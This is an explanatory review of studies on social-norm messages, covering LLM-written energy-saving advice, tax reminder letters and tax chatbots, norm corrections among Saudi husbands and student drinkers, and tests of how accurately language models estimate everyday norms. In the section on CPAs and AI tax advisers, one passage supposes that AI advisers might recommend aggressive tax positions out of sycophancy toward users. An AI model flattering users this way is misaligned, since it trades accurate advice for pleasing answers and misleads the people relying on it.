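In *Potential of large language model-powered nudges*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University in Beijing tested what happens when a language model adds personal advice to such comparisons. They surveyed 1,515 students, of whom 1,416 gave valid answers. One group saw no message. Another saw a sample report with usage figures and a comparison with other students, and a third saw the same report with model-written tips and estimates of what each would save. On a five-point scale, students' intention to save water and energy averaged 3.63 with no message, 3.79 with the report alone and 3.93 with the report and tips.

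The students had already said how much their roommates and other people around them saved water and energy. Li and colleagues tested how strongly this perceived descriptive norm predicted each student's own intentions. The coefficient was 0.21 in the group that saw no message, 0.16 in the group that saw the report, and a non-significant 0.08 in the group that saw the report with tips. Li and colleagues conclude that tailored advice makes people rely less on social norms. This is plausible because people who know exactly what to do have less need to copy their neighbours. But the coefficients are correlations within each group, and finding a significant one in one group and a non-significant one in another does not prove that the two differ. The students were also responding to sample reports rather than to their own consumption.

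The same team measured consumption in a field trial, reported in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They enrolled 233 students, at most one per dormitory room, and sent them weekly messages through a chatbot for five weeks in the winter of 2024/25. Every student got a usage report that compared their consumption with that of students of the same gender and level of study. One group got the report as text, another as an image, and a third as an image with advice that OpenAI's o1 models had written from the student's profile, recent usage and earlier replies. Because all three groups got the comparison, the trial tests the effect of the added advice, not the comparison itself.

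Rooms in the advice group used 32.4% less electricity than in the baseline period, compared with 14.1% less in the text group and 16.0% less in the image group. The difference from the text group was 0.56 kWh per room per day (*p* = 0.014). For hot water, the advice group saved 14.1% and the image group 11.5%, but this difference is too small to attribute to the advice. Students reported their own meter readings, and the electricity results cover only the 169 who supplied enough usable data. The advice cost about $8 per student and saved roughly $2, although the cost of running such models has since fallen.

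Advice may suit households that already use little energy better than an average does, because it gives them something to do other than increase their use towards that average. In the trial, electricity use rose and stayed above the baseline in 6.5% of rooms with model-written advice, compared with 16.3% of rooms with the text report. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only a few rooms and the rooms that used more had not necessarily started out low.

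## Tax letters and tax chatbots: norm statements and legal duties

Paying tax is a legal duty, unlike keeping electricity use down to the neighbours' level, and the state can punish people who don't pay. The best tests of norm statements about legal duties come from tax, because tax authorities already write to large numbers of people and have records of who pays. Most of this evidence concerns letters that people wrote. The two AI studies below test help and advice, not norm statements.

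### The law, its enforcement and how many people obey it

A plumber who wonders whether to declare a cash job could hear three true statements about tax.

| Statement | What it describes |
|---|---|
| "Cash income is taxable." | The law |
| "The tax authority audits fewer than 1% of returns." | Its enforcement |
| "Nine out of ten people pay their tax on time." | How many obey it (a descriptive norm) |

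These statements can push the plumber in different directions. The standard economic model of tax evasion, which Allingham and Sandmo published in 1972, deals only with enforcement. Suppose someone owes an amount of tax, *t*, and the authority will catch them with probability *p* if they hide it. If caught, they pay the tax and a fine of *f* times the tax. Their expected gain from hiding it is:

(1 − p)t − pft

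If someone evades $1,000 of tax with a 1% chance of getting caught and a fine equal to the tax, their expected gain is $990 − $10 = $980. A self-interested person who doesn't mind risk would evade whenever *p*, the chance of getting caught, is below 1/(1 + *f*), where *f* is the fine as a fraction of the tax. Here that threshold is 50%.

Audit rates are far too low to explain why so many people pay their taxes. Antinyan and Asatryan (2024) discuss several possible reasons in *Nudging for Tax Compliance*. People may dread an audit even when it is very unlikely. They may have no chance to cheat, because employers and customers report the same income to the tax authority. Or they may pay for moral reasons, including a sense that everybody else does.

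A message about enforcement is meant to raise the reader's estimate of *p* or *f*. A norm statement mentions neither, so if it works, the cause is probably something outside the formula. But a reader who learns that nearly everyone has paid may conclude that the few who haven't are easy to find.

### "Nine out of ten people"

In the best-known trials, Hallsworth, List and colleagues (2017, *The behavioralist as tax collector*) added norm messages to the United Kingdom's standard reminder letter for overdue tax. They ran two field experiments with more than 200,000 people. One message was "Nine out of ten people in the UK pay their tax on time". Another version added that the reader was "currently in the very small minority" who had not yet paid.

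The norm messages increased payment. In one comparison, 8.3% of people paid after the standard letter, and a norm message raised this by 1.2 percentage points, or about 14%. Warwick Business School reports that the "small minority" wording was particularly effective and that the messages brought forward £4.9 million of payments over 23 days. *The behavioralist as tax collector* also found that descriptive norms appeared to work better than injunctive ones.

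These people already owed a sum that the authority knew about. According to NBER's *Innovative Ways to Increase Tax Compliance* (2014), people pay late mainly because they are short of cash or put it off. A norm statement may well get a procrastinator to pay this week instead of next month. Persuading someone to declare income that the authority doesn't know about is a different matter. In the working-paper version, Hallsworth and colleagues describe their subject as paying taxes "rather than declaring" them.

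An earlier experiment in Minnesota did measure what taxpayers declared. In the 1990s the state sent letters to ordinary taxpayers, whether or not they had done anything wrong, and one version stressed that most people comply. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod found that this version had no significant effect on what people reported. The experiment differed from the British one in both its recipients and the outcome it measured, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference explains the null result. A letter can't improve the compliance of someone who already pays in full, and a list of all taxpayers contains many such people.

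### Two councils, two results

A trial in Medway, in south-east England, compared a norm message with a message about enforcement in reminders for Council Tax, a local tax on homes. Over three months, 9,130 households that had missed a payment got one of three reminder letters. Researchers rotated the letters among 35 groups of streets, so each group got every version at some point, and counted how many households paid within seven days.

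| Letter | Paid within seven days |
|---|---|
| Standard reminder | 63.0% |
| Flow chart of the steps towards court, with the household's current position | 69.8% |
| "96% of Medway Council Tax is paid promptly", plus the "very small minority" wording | 75.7% |

The norm letter did significantly better than the flow chart, which suggests that it was more than a veiled threat. But the flow chart was a mild enforcement message. It showed readers that they were two steps from a court summons, but not how likely they were to reach one. The new letters also differed slightly in layout from the standard one, which may explain part of their success. And the "small minority" sentence gives a descriptive norm but also shows readers that the council has noticed them. In an area with about 110,000 households liable for the tax, a late payer might reasonably feel exposed.

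John and Blume tested a norm message at a council in inner London in 2014–15, and the Institute for Public Relations summarises the results. Residents got a simplified bill with only the key information, a message that 95% of residents pay their council tax, both, or neither. The simplified bill increased the share who paid in full by 4%, but the norm message had no effect, either alone or with the simplified bill.

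The following year the council simplified everybody's bill and tried the norm message again. 2% fewer people paid in full with the message than without it, an apparent backfire. This is weaker evidence than the first result because the second comparison was not randomised.

The most plausible reason the councils got different results is that they wrote to different people. Medway wrote only to people who were already late, so "you are in the minority" was true of them. The London council wrote to every household before that month's payment was due, and most were going to pay anyway. Its residents were also younger and moved more often, so they may have cared less about what others in the borough did. But lateness can't be the whole explanation. Homonoff and colleagues sent a norm message to late payers in an American state and found no improvement over an ordinary letter, while a detailed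 account of the penalties did increase payment.

### Norms against threats, across many trials

Antinyan and Asatryan conducted a meta-analysis of such experiments. The 270 estimates in their main sample, drawn from 53 papers, measure whether people complied at all, not how much they paid. They sorted messages into plain reminders, deterrence (audits and penalties) and "tax morale", which covers descriptive norms, appeals to duty, reminders of what taxes pay for and a few messages that fit nowhere else.

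| What people received | Estimated share who complied |
|---|---|
| No letter | 25.0% |
| Reminder | 27.7% |
| Reminder with a tax-morale message | 29.1% |
| Reminder with a deterrence message | 30.9% |

The 25% starting point is low because more than half of the estimates come from people who were already late. Two-thirds of the gain from a letter with a tax-morale message comes from the reminder alone. The message itself adds 1.4 percentage points, while a deterrence message adds 3.2. When Antinyan and Asatryan compared messages within the same experiment, descriptive norms did 2.3 points worse than deterrence and no better or worse than the other moral appeals. So Medway, where the norm worked better than the threat, is an exception.

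Even 1.4 points may be too high, because the sample shows signs of publication bias. Small, imprecise trials lean towards positive results, and suspiciously many estimates only just reach statistical significance. In one alternative analysis that let the true effect vary between studies, the tax-morale effect was about the same size but no longer distinguishable from zero. The averages also don't isolate what a norm statement adds to a threat, because letters that combined the two counted as deterrence.

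The effects were 2.7 points larger for late payers and appeared weaker after two months, although the latter difference was only marginally significant. Antinyan and Asatryan suggest that authorities write again shortly before the next deadline. As a second explanation for why threats do better, they propose that moral motives might matter a great deal to whether people pay but still be hard to change with a letter.

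The meta-analysis provides little evidence about honest reporting. About 60% of its estimates measure whether people paid, and about 20% measure whether they filed a return. The tax-morale effect on paying was 1.5 points and statistically significant. The effect on filing was 1.3 points with a standard error of 2.1, so there could be a useful gain or none. A return filed on time can also be false. Studies of the amounts people declare use measures too different to average. The norm effect that the tax trials support best is therefore faster payment of a known debt by people who are late.

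### When homeowners learn how many others appeal

Two experiments in Dallas County, Texas, studied property tax appeals, which the law leaves up to the homeowner. Homeowners there pay tax on the estimated market value of their house and may appeal if they think the estimate is too high. Most appeals succeed, and a successful one can save hundreds of dollars a year.

The earlier experiment tested descriptive norms directly, without AI. Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025), in *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?*, surveyed 3,681 homeowners in 2022, a few weeks before the appeal deadline. The homeowners guessed how many owners of similarly priced homes appealed, how many of the richest 1% did, and how much they themselves could expect to save. For each question, a random half then saw the correct answer. County records later showed who had appealed.

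People believed the figures and revised their guesses. But learning that more of their peers or more rich people appealed did not make them more likely to appeal. Each additional $100 of expected savings did raise the chance of an appeal, by 1.3 percentage points. Of 84 experts asked to predict the results, 76% had expected the figure for similar homes to increase appeals.

The statistics also didn't change homeowners' own moral views of appeals, much as Deutchman and colleagues found with their scenarios, perhaps because few homeowners disapproved of appeals to begin with. In a separate survey, Americans rated the acceptability of property tax appeals at an average of 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 3, while three forms of illegal evasion averaged between 0.6 and 1.0. If few people feel guilty about appealing, hearing that others do it can't relieve much guilt. Holz and colleagues accept that norms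 could matter more for more stigmatised kinds of avoidance, so their null result doesn't show that a claim such as "most people leave their tips off the return" would have no effect.

### A chatbot that helps with the appeal

Four years later, some of the same researchers ran another study in Dallas County to test an AI chatbot. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) recruited 645 households and gave all of them a website with personalised information about their property, evidence for an appeal and instructions for filing it. Half, chosen at random, also got the chatbot, which answered questions about their case, and 78% of these households started a conversation.

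Among households with the chatbot, 50.5% filed an appeal without hiring a human agent, compared with 41.4% of those without it. The 95% confidence interval for this 9.1-point gain is roughly 1 to 17 points, so the chatbot probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The team mailed 45,200 invitations, and the participants were the small fraction who took the trouble to visit a website about property tax, so they were also unusual households.

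The website already contained the facts, and the conversations suggest that the chatbot helped people decide how to use them. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* gives the example of choosing which nearby homes best supported a claim that the estimate was too high. Households with the chatbot spent 17.3 minutes on the site, compared with 12.1 for those without it, and more of them uploaded their own evidence.

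The increase in appeals was smaller among households with less education, cheaper homes or a minority background. These differences are large but imprecisely estimated, and not all are statistically significant. If they are real, a free tool open to everyone in the group widened the gap between those who already knew how to use the system and those who didn't.

This experiment tested help with a lawful choice, not the effect of norm statements. The preregistered plan, *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz, 2026), compares the website with and without a chatbot, and a more human-like version called Marina with a plainer one called TaxBot. Neither comparison varied what the chatbot told people about how many others appeal or whether others approve. The chatbot may have made such remarks in conversation, but their effect couldn't be separated from that of its other help. Appealing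 is also neither compliance nor evasion, so the rise in appeals doesn't show whether a chatbot makes people more or less law-abiding. Taken with the 2022 survey, the result suggests that practical help can change what people do in a setting where information about their neighbours did not.

### Cautious and aggressive advice

Swider's randomised experiment in *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors* comes closer to testing a verdict on what the law allows. The 302 American participants read about Alex, a self-employed web developer who buys lunch in a café during video calls with clients and wants to know whether the lunches are tax-deductible. Participants learned that the rules are unclear and that the chance of an audit is below 1% on average.

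Four groups then read a reply to Alex from either an AI chatbot or a certified public accountant (CPA). Every reply had the same paragraph explaining why the case was a grey area and differed only in the last sentence, where the adviser concluded that the meals were deductible (aggressive advice) or were not (cautious advice). A fifth group read the explanatory paragraph as the result of Alex's own research, with no verdict. Participants predicted whether Alex would claim the deduction and said how sure they were. Swider combined the answers into a score from −10 (certain that Alex would not claim) to +10 (certain that Alex would).

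| Advice | From the AI | From the accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive: "deductible" | 6.63 | 7.97 |
| Cautious: "not deductible" | −1.80 | −2.03 |
| No advice | 3.97 | 3.97 |

The reasoning was identical in all five groups, so the verdict alone moved the scores, which is close to deference. The AI's verdict changed the average prediction from claiming to not claiming.

Swider's participants rated Alex as slightly more likely to rely on advice from the accountant than from the AI (7.52 against 6.94 out of 10), and much more likely to rely on aggressive advice than on cautious advice (8.30 against 6.13). Swider concludes that people who prepare their own returns prefer advice that saves them tax. The table supports a more modest reading. Participants already expected Alex to claim the deduction, so aggressive advice mostly confirmed what they thought, and the scale left less room above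 the starting point than below it. The AI's aggressive advice moved the average 44% of the way to the top of the scale and its cautious advice moved it 41% of the way to the bottom, so on that measure the AI was about equally persuasive in both directions.

Nobody in this experiment filed a return or stood to lose money. Asking about a fictional taxpayer reduces the temptation to give a respectable answer, but participants may have predicted that Alex would follow the advice because the story was about seeking advice. They also read a fixed reply and could not question it. Swider leaves open whether real AI advisers recommend more aggressive positions than accountants do. They might if sycophancy extends to tax questions, since users usually hope to hear "yes, you can deduct that".

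### From the authority's letter to the assistant's reply

Swider's design shows how the three kinds of statement can be separated. The advice concerned the law, and all participants received the same information about enforcement. They never learned how many self-employed people claim such lunches. The effect of adding a norm statement, such as "most freelancers deduct these", remains unknown.

Holz and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was no causal evidence on how taxpayers use AI tax agents, and they ran a trial to provide some. Neither their trial nor Swider's experiment separates an AI's statements about what the law is, how it is enforced and how many people obey it. Researchers have tested whether people obey arbitrary rules that ChatGPT sets, but such rules have no legal force. A direct test would randomly assign people who ask an assistant about undeclared income to be told the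 law alone, the law and the audit rate, or the law and the share of people who declare such income. Tax records could then show what they declared.

The results from the letters may not hold in such a test. A reminder comes from an authority that can take the reader to court, and it shows the reader that the authority knows about the debt. An assistant has no such power, and its user may be asking because nobody knows about the money yet. The user's question is also about reporting, where the evidence that norm statements work is weakest.

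An accurate answer could even do harm. Suppose someone owes $1,000 in tax on hidden income, would face a fine equal to the tax, and believes the chance of getting caught is 10%. By the formula above, their expected gain from staying silent is $800. If an assistant mentions that the authority audits fewer than 1% of returns, and they take that as their own risk, the expected gain rises to more than $980. The average may not apply to them, because an authority can choose whom to audit by comparing returns with what customers and banks have reported. Stating the descriptive norm is just as risky if many people in the user's trade hide cash income, because an accurate figure would then resemble the sign about past visitors who took petrified wood.

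## Saudi husbands and student drinkers: correcting mistaken beliefs about others

A norm misperception is a widespread mistaken belief about what others do or approve of. When the truth is better than people assume, hearing it may improve their behaviour. Researchers have tried to correct such beliefs among husbands in Saudi Arabia, with encouraging results, and among student drinkers, mostly in the United States, with disappointing results. None of the norm statements they tested came from an AI.

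### How most people can be wrong about most people

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold one opinion, wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one, and therefore act against their own view. The mistake can sustain itself because people who fear disapproval keep quiet, and others take their silence for agreement. In 1968, for example, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation.

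A simplified version of the reasoning shows why the truth can change conduct. Suppose a man would gain *b* from his wife taking a job outside the home, and would suffer a loss of *s* if every other man disapproved. If he believes that a share *q* of them disapprove, he will agree to the job when:

b > qs

In the experiment below, men guessed on average that 63% of the others supported women working outside the home, so *q* was 0.37. The true figure was 87%, so the correct *q* was 0.13. Men whose *b* lies between 0.13*s* and 0.37*s* refuse only because they are mistaken, and the correct figure should change their decision without changing their values. It should not affect a man who cares little about disapproval or sees no benefit in the job.

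Those figures also show that the Saudi case fits the definition only loosely, because the average man already believed that a majority agreed with him and was wrong only about how large it was.

### A show of hands in Riyadh

In October 2017, Bursztyn and colleagues brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city. The average participant knew half of the others in the room. On their phones, the men anonymously answered questions about the labour market, including whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many of the others had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

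Next, a random half of the men saw a chart of how the men in their own session had answered. Each man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. The choice mattered because, by custom, husbands usually have the final word on whether their wives work. Three to five months later, the researchers followed up by phone and were able to compare 381 of the men.

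| Outcome | Men who saw no chart | Men who saw the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% (difference not significant) |

The later results rest on small numbers. The interview figures, which the husbands reported, amount to 2 wives in one group and 11 in the other. The job service also emailed its users vacancies every week, which may have led to some of the applications. But the change in belief lasted. At follow-up, men who had seen the chart guessed that 57% of their neighbours supported women working outside the home, while the other men guessed 44%.

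If the chart worked by correcting a mistaken belief, it should have influenced only the men who held one. Sign-ups rose from 21.4% to 33.5% among men who had not overestimated support, nearly all of whom had guessed too low. Among men who had guessed too high, sign-ups went from 30.9% to 28.2%, a change that could easily be due to chance. This pattern fits the idea that the chart corrected mistaken beliefs, although the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.115).

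Men might have said they supported women's work to please the researchers. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national survey of about 1,500 married men. Some read three statements about the labour market, and others read the same three plus the one about women. Both groups reported how many statements they agreed with, without saying which. The difference between the groups' average counts gives the share who supported women's work. It was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

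A further experiment used a finding from that survey in a message closer to what an assistant might write. A Saudi survey company phoned 291 women who had expressed interest in a day's work as interviewers. They could call respondents from home for 200 riyals, or interview people in shopping malls for 240 riyals plus transport. The company told all of them that it supported women's employment, and also told a random half that 82% of young married men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Of the women who heard the 82% figure, 33.3% chose the mall, compared with 18.1% of the others. Company records show that 26.5% and 15.3% respectively turned up to do the job. The added statement therefore changed real decisions about paid work, though the job lasted only a day.

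Bursztyn and colleagues tested an injunctive norm in both experiments, and the choice probably mattered. Only 4% of the men in their national survey had a wife who worked outside the home. A caller could also have truthfully told women this, but the research on minority practices that Schorn reviewed suggests that the figure might have discouraged them.

### How much other students drink

Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz reported in 1986 that students at one American college overestimated how often and how much their peers drank, and how permissive their peers were about drinking. If students drank partly to keep up with an average they had overestimated, learning the true average might lead them to drink less. Colleges began to publicise survey results, telling students, for example, that most of them have no more than four drinks at a party.

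The misperception is well established. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Social Norms theories confirmed in study* (2005) describes a survey of more than 76,000 students at 130 institutions, most of whom overestimated their peers' drinking. Those misperceptions were strongly linked to the students' own alcohol misuse. Perkins taught at the college that published this account. The link also doesn't show which causes which. Heavy drinkers may assume that everyone drinks as they do, in which case correcting the belief might not change their drinking.

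Randomised trials can separate the two. *Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students* (Foxcroft, Moreira and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 70 of them, with 44,958 students. Most tested personal feedback, which compares a student's own drinking with what others actually drink, and a few tested campus-wide campaigns. The table gives the pooled differences, in standard deviations, between students who got norm information and students who got none.

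| Outcome | Up to three months | Four months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Binge drinking | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Amount drunk | −0.14 | −0.08 |

The longer-term effects are equivalent to students having 12.8 drinks a week instead of 13.7, and to 41.2% of them binge drinking in a month instead of 43.9%. Even these small effects may be overestimates, because students reported their own drinking and nearly always knew that they had received the feedback, and because the pattern of published results suggested that some unfavourable trials may be missing. Foxcroft and colleagues judged the effects too small to matter for policy, and Cochrane's *Social norms interventions are not effective enough on their own* gives the same verdict.

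*New Meta-Analysis of Social Norms Interventions* (2015), a post by supporters of the campaigns on a website devoted to the approach, fairly objected that an earlier version of the review included only three trials of marketing campaigns. The evidence on campaigns is thin. The later version pooled two trials for alcohol-related problems after four months or more, and their results differed sharply and averaged near zero (−0.03). But the small effects of personal feedback come from many more trials, so a shortage of campaign studies can't explain them.

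Feedback appears to have changed students' beliefs more readily than their drinking. Foxcroft and colleagues mention an earlier review by Walters in which feedback seemed to correct students' perceptions of how much others drank. Beliefs also changed more than behaviour in Riyadh, where the men's estimates of their neighbours' support rose by 13 points and their wives' employment rose by 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

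### Why the husbands changed more than the drinkers

The Saudi and student results differ less when both are expressed in standard deviations. The rise in Saudi sign-ups, calculated from the published percentages, is about 0.19 standard deviations, not much more than the effect the student trials found in the first three months. The later results differ more. Wives' job applications rose by about 0.34 standard deviations, several times the long-term effect on drinking, though employment rose by only about 0.07. Applying for a job is easier to change than having one, because getting a job also depends on an employer.

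The two cases probably differ mainly in what people already wanted. Most of the Saudi men supported women's work before they saw the chart, and a second income was attractive too, so the chart removed an obstacle to something they already favoured. A student who learns that others drink less loses one reason to drink, but may still enjoy it. In the review by Walters, feedback was possibly more effective among students who drank for social reasons, as this explanation would predict.

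Opinions are also harder to see than drinking. In a later survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 59% of Saudi men reported that their male friends and relatives rarely or very rarely discussed whether women should work outside the home. Men underestimated support by about 4 points if their circles discussed it very often, and by 40 if their circles very rarely did. There was therefore little other evidence to contradict a chart of private opinions. By contrast, a student who reads that most people drink moderately may get the opposite impression at the next party, because the loudest drinkers are the easiest to remember.

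The messages also differed. The men in Riyadh saw the answers of people sitting in the same room, whereas a campus poster describes students in general. Most student trials dealt with a descriptive norm, while the Saudi experiments dealt with an injunctive one. None of the experiments varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. There is also far less Saudi evidence, with a few experiments by one team compared with 70 student trials.

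### Asking an assistant what others really think

The Saudi misperceptions were largest on questions that people would not raise with friends, and a chatbot can answer such questions privately. No trial appears to have shown that a chatbot can correct a mistaken belief about a norm and thereby change the behaviour that the norm governs. Two recent projects each provide part of that evidence.

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), Proma, Pate and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 American presidential election. Participants rated how strongly they believed a political statement on a topic such as immigration or inflation. Some then saw three other participants' answers. The rest saw two participants' answers and one from a bot, which had been given the correct answer and adapted its argument to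 the reader's likely news sources and style of reasoning. Everyone could then revise their rating and choose whom to follow in the next round.

On the five-point scale, people with a bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth, and people without one moved 0.10. About 70% of those with a bot followed it at least once. Even excluding the bot, they followed people with more accurate views than those without a bot did, although part of that difference could arise because other people's bots had already improved the accuracy of the people available to follow. Proma and colleagues did not compare the bot with an equally well-informed human, so the advantage may come from good information rather than from AI.

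The experiment tested persuasion on facts about the country, not statements about what other people do or approve of, and it measured beliefs rather than behaviour. It does suggest that one accurate member can influence a small group whose other members are often wrong.

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a norm misperception in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. They asked 500 American Democrats and Republicans how a typical member of the other party felt about buying environmentally friendly products. Democrats badly misjudged Republicans, believing that the average Republican opposed such products when he or she was mildly in favour. Participants then talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. Afterwards, their estimates were 0.39 points closer to the truth on a five-point scale.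 This part of the research had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from answering the same questions twice.

The bots expressed more extreme views than the voters they represented, but they still helped because they were less wrong than the Democrats had been. The same bot could mislead a user who started with a more accurate estimate.

Lira Luttges and colleagues also measured a real choice in a separate experiment on immigration with 1,069 people. After five minutes with a bot representing the other party, 67% chose to talk with a real member of that party rather than spend three minutes thinking about their own death, compared with 61% after a chat about cats and dogs. The difference may be due to corrected beliefs or to a pleasant first encounter. Any such effect may also be brief, since in another experiment the extra warmth Democrats felt towards Republicans after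 a chat had mostly faded within a week.

To repeat the Saudi result, an assistant would need a true figure for what other people think. Whether models' own statements about people are true is a separate question. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) concerns how much support people think exists. Predicting those perceptions would not be enough, because where people are wrong about each other, a model that reproduced their perceptions would repeat the mistake.

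The figure would also have to match the user's question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's employment, but found markedly different patterns in answers about its effects on the family. If a woman with small children asks whether people would approve of her taking a job, she would learn less than she might think from hearing that 82% of young married men believe women should be allowed to work.

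## Everyday norms: how accurately language models report what people do and approve of

When an assistant writes "most people", usually nobody checks the claim, whereas a council that tells residents how many people pay on time can take the figure from its own records and check it first. Several studies have compared language models' estimates of norms with surveys, or with other answers from the same models. These studies measure how accurate the models are, not how users respond. The evidence is better for injunctive norms than for descriptive ones, because the survey-based tests mostly ask people what they find acceptable or expect, not what they do.

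### Rating 555 everyday scenarios

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) studied injunctive norms in the United States in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and kissing, with 15 situations, such as a church, a bus and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario got about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been retired, to estimate the average American rating of each scenario.

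The measure of accuracy was mean absolute error, the average distance between an estimate and the survey average. GPT-4.5's error was 0.68 points, smaller than the error of any of the 555 participants' own ratings. Three later models did almost as well, with errors of 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 0.81 (GPT-5) and 0.87 (Claude Sonnet 4), and each beat at least 98% of the participants.

The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average while the participants gave their own ratings. The published standard errors imply that ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so someone who knew the average but gave their own opinion would often miss it by more than a point. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, but agree that future research could ask people to predict the average too. The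 models' low error is impressive even without the human comparison.

Some individual errors were large. The table shows four of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst. The later models' estimates are calculated from their published errors.

| Scenario | Survey average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
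| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

Participants may have pictured hymn books when they rated reading in church, and they may have thought of mumbling as a quiet way to talk during a film. All four models overestimated the approval of kissing at the movies, perhaps because kissing is common in films and novels. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60, so a second assistant is not a fully independent check on the first.

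An average rating also doesn't show what share of people approve. Kissing at the movies scored close to the middle of the scale, which could mean that most people were indifferent or that half approved and half objected. An assistant that writes "most people approve" makes a claim about the share, which this study did not test.

### Differences between countries

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, three of the same researchers, extended the test to 90 societies in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). They used a survey in which 25,422 people rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to +2.5, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. The survey samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students.

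Within each society, the models again distinguished acceptable from unacceptable behaviour well, and their estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. They were much worse at estimating how societies differ. For a given scenario, the correlation across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, and the models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey averages did. Both results can hold because some norms are much the same everywhere, such as the norm that people may laugh at a party but not at a funeral, and a model that gave identical estimates for every country would still get these right.

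Accuracy depended on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing but 0.07 for talking, possibly because people write more about cultural differences in conduct that some find vulgar. Prompting in the local language improved accuracy slightly, but none of the four models reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

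The researchers also asked for ratings without naming a country, as a user might. Three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But these default ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th in similarity among the 90 societies. A user who doesn't name a country may therefore get a model's somewhat inaccurate version of American norms.

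Models may also be more accurate about richer and Western countries. UMass Amherst (2026) describes research in which GPT-4o estimated moral concerns more accurately for Western nations. Eriksson and colleagues found smaller errors for more developed societies, but most of that pattern disappeared once they allowed for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios.

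Models had particular trouble judging change over time, which matters for dynamic norms such as "people are more relaxed about this now". The researchers compared the models' estimates for 26 societies, at present and in about 2003, with surveys from both periods. The models got the direction of change right for 46% to 65% of scenarios. Always guessing that a behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right for 56%, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro beat that. The two surveys used different samples, so some of the measured change may not be real. The test covered approval, so it does not directly show how accurate models are when they say that more and more people are doing something.

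### Average, ideal and the first number that comes to mind

When asked about descriptive norms, models may describe people as better than they are. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 separately for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind for quantities such as hours of television or lies told in a week. They expected the first number that came to mind, which they call a sample, to fall on the ideal side of the average.

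For the number of sugary drinks a person has in a week, GPT-4 gave an average of 6.53, an ideal of 0 and a sample of 5.7. The pull towards the ideal is the share of the distance from average to ideal that the sample covers:

(average − sample) / (average − ideal) = (6.53 − 5.7) / (6.53 − 0) = 0.13

The sample was therefore 13% of the way to the ideal. Humans show the same tendency: in an earlier study by Bear and colleagues, people answered the same three questions with 9.17, 2.41 and 5.91, a pull of 48% towards the ideal.

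GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of its average in 24 of 36 categories, more than chance would predict (*p* = 0.033), but this count is poor evidence of a pull towards the ideal. Most of the samples were close to 3, whatever the question. For the calories a person consumes in a day, GPT-4 gave 3.7, against an average of 2,400. Since the ideal is usually lower than the average, and the average is usually above 3, a small number will often be on the ideal side by accident. Going by the published figures, a program that answered "3" to every question would have scored 26 out of 36, two more than GPT-4.

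In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers invented a hobby called glubbing and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly hours, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45. When the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave higher grades for more hours, the samples GPT-4 gave averaged 46.7 hours. When the prompt described it as harmful and reversed the grades, they averaged 36.5. The samples did not shift when the prompt left out the grades or assigned them at random. GPT-4's estimates of the average stayed close to the true average throughout.

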